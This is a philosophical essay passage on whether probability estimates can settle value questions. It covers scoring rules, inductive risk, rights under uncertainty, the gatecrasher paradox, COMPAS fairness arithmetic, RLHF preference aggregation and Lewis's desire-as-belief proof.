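*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends one candidate, locality, which requires a score to depend only on the probability given to what happened. This favours the log score when there are many possible outcomes, but when there are only two, every score meets the requirement. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score,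 according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The choice of score doesn't always matter much. In one comparison of UK inflation forecasts, which the 2011 paper cites, different scores gave similar rankings.

Choosing a score therefore involves some judgement about which mistakes matter, at least when all the available models are wrong. But this judgement doesn't determine the clinic's treatment decisions. After choosing model B by its log score, the clinic could still set its treatment threshold at 1%, 45% or any other value.

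### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on inductive risk

The best-known argument that science requires value judgements comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner's claim is about the scientific method itself, not just the choice of topics, which nearly everyone agrees values influence. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. They therefore have to decide when a hypothesis is probable enough to accept, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

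Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might be for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose the evidence makes it 99.9% probable that the batch contains no active virus. That might be enough for a vet but not for a children's doctor. A scientist who accepted or rejected the batch would make the wrong decision for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the 99.9% probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

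This is a good reply to the argument about accepting hypotheses, but Jeffrey admitted that it faced "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and its picture of science doesn't match science as we know it. For example, physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and need not accept them. He argued that determining that a probability is 99.9% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99.9%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

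Jeffrey seems to be right about the logic. Believing to degree 20% that a patient is ill is different from accepting a claim about one's own degree of belief, and being uncertain about the figure doesn't force anyone to accept one. A doctor who thinks that 10% and 30% are equally likely to be the right figure can average them and act on 20%. In practice, though, the 10% and 30% have to come from somewhere, and nobody has time to question every assumption. *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015) raises this problem for Bayesian statistics, arguing that researchers have to accept one probability model for their priors and another for how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that value judgements can influence which models they accept.

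Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same problem in the raw data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and compared their livers with those of a control group after two years. Over the next 14 years, three other teams re-examined the same slides of liver tissue and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Regulators relied on the study, so too many false negatives could lead to weak regulation, and too many false positives could make it needlessly strict. Maine weakened its water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less dangerous.

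Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to give each slide a probability of cancer, then carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies partly with Rudner's regress, which is no stronger here than before. Her better reply is that, in practice, scientists often don't know the error rates they would need. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are.

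The slides raise a further difficulty for Jeffrey, because it was uncertain what should count as liver cancer. A probability of cancer has no definite meaning until someone defines the disease. Researchers can publish results under several definitions, but they still have to choose which ones.

Douglas still distinguishes facts from values. She accepts Hume's claim that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", and she limits her argument to cases with significant uncertainty and foreseeable consequences. A pathologist's fear of weak regulation may influence how many tumours go into a report, but the report still makes a factual claim about rats.

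Many philosophers now side with Douglas. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes a judgement that the debate over whether such values have a legitimate role in science has "largely come to a close". But Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply.

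Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but that scientists who advise policy makers still have to make value judgements for practical reasons. If a minister wants to hear "likely" or "unlikely", for instance, the adviser has to round the probability, and rounding it up risks a different mistake from rounding it down.

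### Values in machine learning

Philosophers have recently extended these arguments to machine learning. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers who train a program to sort cases into two classes have to make social value judgements when they set the costs of errors used in training. This can change the numbers that the program outputs. Suppose a developer minimises log loss but counts every ill patient ten times, because missing a case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment. For a patient with a true risk $p$, the best output is then

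$$q = \frac{10p}{10p + (1-p)}$$

which is about 71% for a patient with a 20% risk. A doctor who read this as the probability of disease would be badly misled. A doctor who compared it with the 9% threshold from earlier would count the extra cost of a missed case twice. If the program instead recommended treatment whenever its output was above 50%, it would treat every patient with a true risk above 1/11, which is the right policy for the developer's costs. This program does have a decision loss built in, but only because the developer chose the factor of ten.

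Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan argue more generally that every learning algorithm depends on values. Training data are always compatible with many general rules, so an algorithm needs further assumptions to choose between them, and in their view these assumptions bring in values. Sterkenburg replies that the assumptions may be beliefs about the subject matter. An early neural network for reading handwritten digits, for example, relied on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. The training data didn't prove this, but it is a claim about images and could be false. The need for further assumptions therefore doesn't show that an algorithm depends on moral or social values.

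Sterkenburg nonetheless thinks that non-epistemic considerations, those not aimed at truth or knowledge, are unavoidable in practice. The designers of the digit reader wanted it to misread as few digits as possible, but they trained it to minimise squared error. They did so partly because their training method needed a loss that changes smoothly, which a count of mistakes doesn't. Sterkenburg leaves open whether to class such convenience with moral and social values.

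Even when the purpose is purely scientific, a convenient loss can fail to measure what researchers want to know. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, discusses networks that physicists trained to compress and reconstruct images of particle jets. The physicists hoped that badly reconstructed images would be signs of unknown physics. But when researchers swapped the ordinary and anomalous images, the network stopped detecting anomalies. They traced the problem to the squared-error loss, which had led the network to focus on bright pixels.

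### Choosing the variables

Anyone estimating probabilities must first decide what to assign them to. A hospital that records deaths but not pain can train a model to predict deaths, but the model will contain no probabilities for pain. A doctor who relies on it may then overlook pain when choosing a treatment. The model's builders have left out information that the decision needs, but this doesn't mean the model assigns a low value to pain.

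Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose a closer connection between goals and descriptions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, engineers usually specify the possible states of the world separately from the rewards. Amir and colleagues instead start from a goal, which they define as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences (sequences of actions and observations). Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, or end. Amir and colleagues take inspiration from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects under one concept, such as "cup", because they serve the same purpose.

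In their example, someone can walk to a park by six routes. If the person cares only about reaching the park, all six belong to one state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass a café and those that don't. A map without cafés would be adequate for the first goal but not for the second.

The proposal is a plausible account of why people with different goals notice different things, but the description doesn't determine the goal. Someone trying to give up coffee needs the same two groups of routes as someone who wants it and ranks them the other way round, so the grouping alone doesn't show which group is better. Amir and colleagues supply the ranking at the start, when they define the goal. They also recognise that the environment limits which experiences are possible. Wanting coffee may lead a person to ask whether a route passes a café, but the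 answer depends on the route.

### Does low log loss imply shared values?

*Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models…*, a question on the forum LessWrong, considers what follows if we treat a model's training loss as a utility function. Developers train most successful AI models with some kind of log loss, so a capable model would have to place some value on truth. Humans also value correct predictions, which means their utility function overlaps with the model's. The post asks why we should expect the parts that don't overlap to dominate.

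The argument fails even if we grant its assumption that a model comes to aim at whatever its training loss measures, which is far from obvious. Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to what happened, whether or not it was good. A 90% forecast of recovery for a patient who recovers gets the same score as a 90% forecast of death for a patient who dies. Leaving aside predictions that affect the outcome, the score does not favour recovery over death.

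Suppose a doctor and a poisoner both value accuracy, *A*, but the doctor wants the patient to survive and the poisoner wants the patient to die. If *U* is the value the doctor places on survival, their utilities are *A* + *U* and *A* − *U*. When they decide whether to give the patient a drug, and the choice won't affect how accurate their beliefs are, *A* is the same for both options and cancels out, so they make opposite choices however much each of them values accuracy. If giving the drug would teach them something, a strong enough interest in accuracy could lead both to give it, even if the patient had refused.

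According to the post, predicting other agents is one thing humans and capable models have in common. But predicting what people want doesn't require wanting them to have it. For example, a successful fraudster may understand a victim's wishes very well.

Value judgements can therefore influence how a model is built without determining the loss used to make decisions with it. Suppose the pathologists in the dioxin study had classed every doubtful slide as cancer because they feared weak regulation more than strict regulation. This would have raised the estimated risk. Two regulators could then accept that estimate and still set different limits, because one gave more weight to public health and the other to the cost of compliance.

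## Can probabilities settle what rights people have and whose preferences count?

Most people think a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would give the patient two more years of good health on average. We could get the same answer by adding a large loss for operating without consent. Philosophers disagree about whether adding that loss would explain why the operation is wrong or merely produce the right verdict.

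### Limits, weights and rules

On one view, the patient's right limits what the surgeon may do, rather than being another item in the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls such limits agent-centred constraints. A constraint against killing gives a person a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent other killings. Someone who accepts it should not kill one person even to prevent five murders. If killing were only a very bad outcome, five killings would be worse than one, and the sum would favour killing the one. Absolutists, such as Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that some constraints apply whatever the consequences.

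The opposing view treats rights as large weights. If a theory lets someone kill an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more others, we can represent it by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as a death the agent fails to prevent. Rights could also be rules justified by their results. If a hospital's surgeons overrode refusals whenever they thought it best, patients would be frightened away, so a strict rule about consent may do more good than case-by-case judgement. On this view, surgeons should follow the rule even when breaking it would help, but the hospital should replace it if another rule would do more good.

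These views often agree about what to do, and a theorist can usually translate a constraint into a weight by counting its violation as part of the outcome. But they disagree about which facts matter. A model could estimate how many patients who refuse the operation later regret it. That estimate is important to someone who thinks the right to refuse is justified by its results, and much less important to someone who thinks the decision belongs to the patient, but it doesn't settle which of them is correct.

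### How much risk of violating a right is too much?

Every act carries some chance of violating a right. Someone who drives a friend to the airport, for example, might kill a pedestrian. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how an absolutist could deal with this. Forbidding every act with any chance of violating a right would rule out nearly everything, and forbidding only acts that are certain to violate one would rule out almost nothing, so the absolutist is left with a threshold probability, such as 5%, above which an act is wrong whatever its benefits.

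A model can estimate the chance that a driver will hit someone, but it doesn't supply the threshold above which that risk is impermissible. The doctor's treatment threshold came from comparing how bad two errors would be. An absolutist about rights can't use that method, because it would weigh a violation against other harms. Critics therefore object that any threshold the absolutist picks is arbitrary.

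In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a probability threshold without specifying how much worse it is to break a promise than to miss a game. Someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment, that breaking one is worse than any disappointment, and that without a promise the game would be better than painting. If the chance of a promise is at least 50%, then for every level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels it is more likely. Economists call this advantage stochastic dominance, and Tarsney thinks it is irrational to reject an option that has it. Below 50%, painting loses the advantage because the game is more likely to be at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken.

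The argument is elegant, but a 50% threshold is far too high for serious rights. It would let a judge punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that absolutists may also need stricter principles and presents the result as a minimum. The threshold also depends on the alternatives. It falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that the team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

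Thresholds face a further problem, which Jackson and Smith (2006) raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Suppose that the marksman may shoot a skier who is causing an avalanche deliberately, but must never shoot one who is doing so unknowingly. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent in this sense, and the limit is 5%. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

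$$1 - (1-0.04)^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden. It is hard to see how the marksman could be permitted to shoot each skier, whether or not he shoots the other, but not permitted to shoot both.

One reply is to assess each shot separately and ignore the combined risk. This becomes awkward if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney argues that he still makes two choices, as long as he could have shot either skier alone. If the only possible shot would kill both, he makes only one choice, which carries a 7.84% risk and is forbidden. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive, since the same shot with the same consequences is permissible only if the marksman had other shots available.

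Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, suggest basing the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, neither skier can object, because neither faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both. Huemer gives a strong counterexample in which a soldier can end a just war either by shooting one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier must choose the missile, because no inhabitant faces a risk above 10%.

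The difficulty disappears if rights have finite weights. Huemer proposes that if a violation that is certain to occur has weight *W*, one with probability *p* should have weight *p* × *W*. Suppose that killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 100 people die. Each shot has an expected harm equivalent to 4 deaths and saves 10 people, so the two together have an expected harm equivalent to 8 deaths and save 20. Expected harms add up, so two acts that are each worth doing are also worth doing together. But if rights have finite weights, a large enough benefit can outweigh any right.

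Some philosophers try to stop large benefits from justifying the killing of an innocent person by capping how much those benefits count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. An agent may then never do what is certain to kill an innocent person, but may take up to a 10% risk of doing so to save enough people. Near the cap, however, saving another thousand lives adds almost no value.

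Tarsney also has an argument that makes absolutism itself look unstable. It seems permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. A thousand people could each permissibly do this on separate occasions, even though at least one innocent person would almost certainly die. It is hard to see why one person could not permissibly take the same thousand risks, or take them all at once by pressing a single button. Through small steps like these, the argument reaches the conclusion that it is permissible to kill ten innocent people, whose names the killer knows, to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject at least one step to avoid this conclusion, and none is easy to reject.

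Even so, replacing constraints with weights may leave out the wrong of endangering people who aren't harmed. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has arguably wronged the children by putting them at risk. Standard expected utility theory gives each outcome a value that doesn't depend on how likely the other outcomes were, so it values this outcome the same as if the drive had been safe all along. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits them. Driving may meet this condition, since most people who live near a road also use roads. A factory that exposed its neighbours to the same probability of death and gave them nothing in return would not.

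### The gatecrasher case

Courts can't avoid these questions, because any system that punishes the guilty will sometimes punish the innocent. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not, which legal probabilists interpret as a threshold of 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports that critics have attacked this approach since the 1970s, partly by arguing that it dehumanises trials.

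The best-known difficulty comes from a 1977 example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, which Schauer (2021) quotes in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. If the organiser sues one spectator, the probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" for the spectator to lose, and most people who consider the case seem to agree. Ross notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that mock jurors in a 1992 experiment were also reluctant to impose liability based on statistics alone.

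The number of errors doesn't explain this reluctance. If the court held all 1,000 spectators liable, it would be wrong about 499 of them, and if it held nobody liable, it would be wrong about 501. When the two errors are equally bad, holding everyone liable therefore has a slightly lower expected loss. But the organiser would end up with 1,499 admission fees from 1,000 people.

Schauer thinks the paradox depends on a mistake about legal procedure. A claimant has to accuse the defendant of a particular act, such as climbing the fence at a certain place and time. With no other evidence, the chance that a given spectator made a particular one of the 501 illegal entries is 1 in 1,000. This is a good answer to Cohen, but Schauer recognises that it doesn't help with another famous case, in which a bus hits a pedestrian on a route where one company runs 75% of the buses. There is no other evidence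 about whose bus it was. The act is specific, yet many people think it wrong to hold the company liable.

Other explanations look for a defect in the evidence. One is that the statistic is not sensitive to the truth. The figure would still be 50.1% if the spectator had paid, whereas an eyewitness would probably have testified differently. Martin Smith's explanation is that an eyewitness's mistake would need explaining, by bad light or a lie for example, but nothing would need explaining if the spectator turned out to be one of the 499 who paid. Others argue that a court should not act against someone without knowing that they are liable, and that statistics alone cannot provide this knowledge.

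Ross finds these conditions too strict. Every false verdict would fail a sensitivity requirement, even one based on several convincing eyewitnesses who all happened to be mistaken. Smith's condition would exclude a DNA match with a 1 in 10 million chance of error, because coincidental matches sometimes happen and need no special explanation.

It is also unclear why a court should accept more mistakes in order to use a better kind of evidence. David Enoch and colleagues answer that courts affect how people act. If spectators would be liable whether or not they paid, the law would give them no reason to pay. This argument fits the rodeo case well but not the DNA case, since someone deciding whether to commit a crime doesn't expect to match the sample if they stay at home. Other writers appeal to fairness, objecting that judging a spectator by the crowd's behaviour ignores the person's capacity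 to act differently, or that a rule certain to penalise 499 honest people denies them due process.

None of these explanations fits every case, and courts sometimes rely on statistics. British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos-related disease on evidence of risk, because workers often can't prove which period of exposure made them ill. Some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers by market share. Refusing to use such evidence would have left the victims with no remedy. The dispute in the gatecrasher case is mostly about what a court owes a defendant, so a more precise estimate than 50.1% would do little to resolve it.

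Courts also don't combine probabilities in the way that caused trouble for the marksman. Schauer imagines a man whom four women independently accuse of sexual assault, with an 80% chance that each accusation is true. The chance that he is guilty of at least one assault is 99.84%, but a court that required more than 90% for each charge would acquit him of all four. Schauer suggests that the law may be wrong to judge each charge separately. Whether to combine the charges is a choice about which probability should matter, and it can determine whether the man goes to prison.

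### What the fairness results rule out

Many American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that one of these, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

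Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings could be correct. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. These four numbers always satisfy

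$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose that the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but that half of group X reoffends and only a fifth of group Y does:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
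| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four in five high-risk labels are correct, so a group with more correct labels also has more mistaken ones. Group X has more reoffenders, so it gets more of both, and the mistaken labels are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in group X is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group Y.

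The base rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger, partly because the program also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

When base rates differ, the three rates can't all be equal across the groups unless the program never labels a non-reoffender high risk. The arithmetic doesn't determine which rate should be allowed to differ. Designers could reduce group X's false positive rate to 5% and keep its PPV at 0.8, but the program would then miss 80% of the group's reoffenders. They could instead raise group Y's false positive rate to 20% by labelling more of its members high risk, but half of the group's high-risk labels would then be wrong.

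The choice depends partly on what happens to people labeled high risk. If the label adds two years to a sentence, non-reoffenders serve an average of 0.4 extra years in group X and 0.1 in group Y. If the label leads to extra help with housing or addiction, people wrongly labeled low risk may have more reason to complain. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The base rates also need scrutiny, because people whom the police watch more closely are more likely to be caught reoffending.

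The formula doesn't show that fairness is impossible. Someone might think that defendants have a right to a label that means the same thing whatever their race, but no right to equal false positive rates. The formula allows a program to respect that right, but it doesn't support the claim that defendants have it.

### Majorities, averages and pooled comparisons

People can also disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose that 60% of a town's residents prefer plan A to plan B by 1 unit of utility each, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units each. A would win a majority vote, but B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units per resident. Everyone could know these figures and still disagree about which plan the town should adopt.

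The figures also depend on comparing utilities between people, and people's choices between lotteries don't give us a way to do that. If we instead scored the plan each resident prefers as 1 and the other as 0, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. This treats people equally in one sense, but it ignores the possibility that B's supporters have much more at stake.

Developers face this problem when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that gives each answer a number. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

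$$p(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

If 60% of people prefer *a*, the best fit has *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This difference would be the same whether the minority preferred *b* by 5 units or by 500, or if everyone had identical values and chose *a* 60% of the time because they were careless. The model accurately describes how often people choose each answer, but training the chatbot to maximise *u* turns this description into a goal.

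Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what this procedure does with disagreement in general. They assume unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any number. The model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another answer. With two answers, this is the same as a majority vote. With three, it can be different. Suppose that 60% of people rank *A* above *B* above *C*, and 40% rank *B* above *C* above *A*:

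| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 60% over *B*, 60% over *C* | 60% |
| *B* | 40% over *A*, 100% over *C* | **70%** |
| *C* | 40% over *A*, 0% over *B* | 20% |

A majority prefers *A* to each of the others, but the reward model ranks *B* highest. If *C*, which is nobody's first choice, had been left out, *A* would have won. The developers' choice of which answers to compare can therefore change what the chatbot learns to say. People can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If *A*'s supporters pretended to prefer *C* to *B*, the count for *B* would fall to 40% and *A* would win.

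Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. If users had instead scored the answers numerically on a common scale, a least-squares fit would have recovered the average utility, and the chatbot might have kept mentioning the grant.

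Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of scores for each answer so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict. Penalising answers with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. But the same penalty might lower the scores of answers that mention the Pell Grant, because users disagree about those too. Developers still have to decide which disagreements call for caution and which call for protecting a minority.

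### Should AI systems follow observed preferences?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to training AI systems on observed human behaviour. The people who provide feedback may not represent the people whom the system affects. Some people refuse to take part, and among those who do take part, some tend to agree with whatever they are asked and some favour the first or last option in a list. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. Rodemann and colleagues prefer to start from explicit principles where possible, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them.

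Their statistical points are convincing but don't fully support the conclusion. Calling a sample biased presupposes a population it should represent, and statistics doesn't determine whether that population includes only paying users or also people the system affects without their knowledge. Even with perfect data on everyone, we would still have to choose between majorities, averages and Borda counts. Explicit principles are useful because others can inspect and criticise them, but somebody must still choose them.

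Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more broadly against what they call the preferentist approach. This approach holds that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often change them, and may hold values that they can't place on a single scale. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a sadist's preferences can be as consistent as anyone else's.

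They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A standard for college advisers, for example, could require a chatbot to tell students about grants they might be eligible for, even if most users found this tedious. The proposal fits well with the idea of rights as limits, because people can agree on protections that a majority is not allowed to vote away.

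A preferentist could reply that this reintroduces preferences, since people negotiate for what they want. The outcome may depend on who takes part and who can do without an agreement, whereas a sum of preferences at least includes everyone's. Preferentists could also restrict the sum to preferences that people would keep after learning more and thinking carefully, which might exclude some of the uninformed or sadistic ones.

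There is also a formal argument for adding up people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a form of utilitarianism follows from expected utility theory, impartiality between people, and the principle that we should choose one option over another if it gives each person better prospects. Anyone who refuses to add up utilities for a fixed group of people therefore has to reject one of these premises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the claim that rationality requires maximising expected utility. Someone who accepts all three premises still needs a way to compare utilities between people. Impartiality is also a moral principle, which no record of people's choices could establish.

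Both sides face the question of who counts. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is only ever aligned for someone, to some degree and with some drawbacks, so alignment is largely a problem of governance. In predictive policing, where programs use past arrests to predict crime, the people under most surveillance have the least power to correct the program's mistakes. A police force could satisfy its own preferences, and those of most voters, without asking the people it watches most. Those people could demand a place in the negotiations or more weight in the sum of preferences, or they could claim a right against such surveillance.

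## Could value be one more fact for the model to estimate?

People disagree about what would be good, but they also disagree about ordinary facts, such as how many patients a drug cures. If there are facts about what is good, an accurate enough model might assign them probabilities, as it does for disease. A doctor could then look up the probability that treating a patient would be good, without anyone having to supply a loss separately. Russell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. If wanting something is just believing that it would be good, a model with accurate beliefs about value would also have goals.

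### Lewis's proof

The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute the idea that desire is a kind of belief in *Desire as belief* (1988), and gave a simpler proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Let *A* be a proposition, such as that a patient will have an operation, and let *A*° be the proposition that *A* would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that a rational person desires *A* exactly as strongly as they believe *A*°:

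$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

Here *V* is desirability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *P* is probability. Lewis took his account of desirability from Richard Jeffrey, who also argued that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of the operation is the average utility *u* of the ways things could turn out, weighted by how likely each would be if the operation took place:

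$$V(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,u(w)$$

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the proof clearly:

1. Suppose the doctor learns that the operation will take place. The news doesn't change how likely each outcome is *given* that it takes place, so *V*(*A*) stays the same as long as the utilities do. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
2. The thesis must still hold after the news, when the doctor's probability for *A*° is *P*(*A*° | *A*). The desirability of the operation is then *P*(*A*° | *A*).
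3. Before the news, its desirability was *P*(*A*°). Since desirability hasn't changed, *P*(*A*° | *A*) = *P*(*A*°), which means that *A* and *A*° are independent.
4. They must therefore be independent in every state of belief that a rational person could reach by updating on evidence.

This last requirement is impossible to meet, except in trivial cases. Suppose the doctor begins with a probability of 1/2 for *A* and 1/2 for *A*°, and the two are independent. A colleague then says that the hospital is so badly run that it only ever cancels operations that would have been good. This rules out one of the four possibilities, and the other three share its probability equally:

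| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Operation, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No operation, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No operation, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

*A* and *A*° now each have a probability of 2/3. If they were still independent, the probability that both are true would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but the table gives 1/3. According to the thesis, the operation's desirability is now 2/3 and will fall to 1/2 if the doctor learns that the operation will take place, whereas according to Invariance its desirability should not change.

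Lewis concluded that the thesis is false, since he thought it more reasonable to give it up than to give up this way of updating. Weakening the thesis doesn't help much, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. The proof also works if desire only has to be close to belief, or proportional to it, because new evidence can make the two differ widely in either direction.

The example suggests where the thesis goes wrong. At this hospital, an operation going ahead is a bad sign. *V*(*A*) reflects this, because it averages over outcomes in which the operation takes place, but *P*(*A*°) doesn't. If we use *P*(*A*° | *A*) instead, desire and belief agree at 1/2 both before and after the doctor learns that the operation will happen.

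Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that the philosopher Huw Price proposed this repair. Lewis replied that it amounts to a different thesis, on which the desirability of *A* is the probability that something objectively good happens if *A* is true. He called that thesis "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and didn't try to refute it. The proof therefore does not rule out this way of matching desires to beliefs. But under this thesis, two rational people with the same probabilities must want the same things. Campbell suspects that Lewis, as a committed Humean, thought this had no real chance of being true.

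Campbell also argues that anyone who accepts the original thesis must hold that the probability of *A*° is really a conditional probability, which would block the proof. But Lewis argued in 1976 that no fixed proposition can always have a probability equal to a given conditional probability. Campbell replies that this result is controversial, but his defence of the thesis works only if the result is wrong.

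### Does learning something change how much we want it?

Some replies question the update. Williams suspects that some propositions could not be a rational person's only new information, and the colleague's remark about the hospital is an odd thing to learn.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, construct a version of the thesis that avoids the contradiction. They treat each possible world as a pair, made up of all the non-evaluative facts and all the facts about value. The probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, so purely non-evaluative evidence never changes a belief about value. The colleague's remark isn't a counterexample, because it concerns both what the hospital does and what would be good.

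This shows that the thesis can be consistent, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to estimate value from data. A model built this way could learn from a million patient records that an operation is safe, but no record could change its probability that a longer life is better than a shorter one. If its initial probabilities about value matched a poisoner's beliefs, no data would change them. Its probabilities about value would work much like a utility function somebody had chosen in advance.

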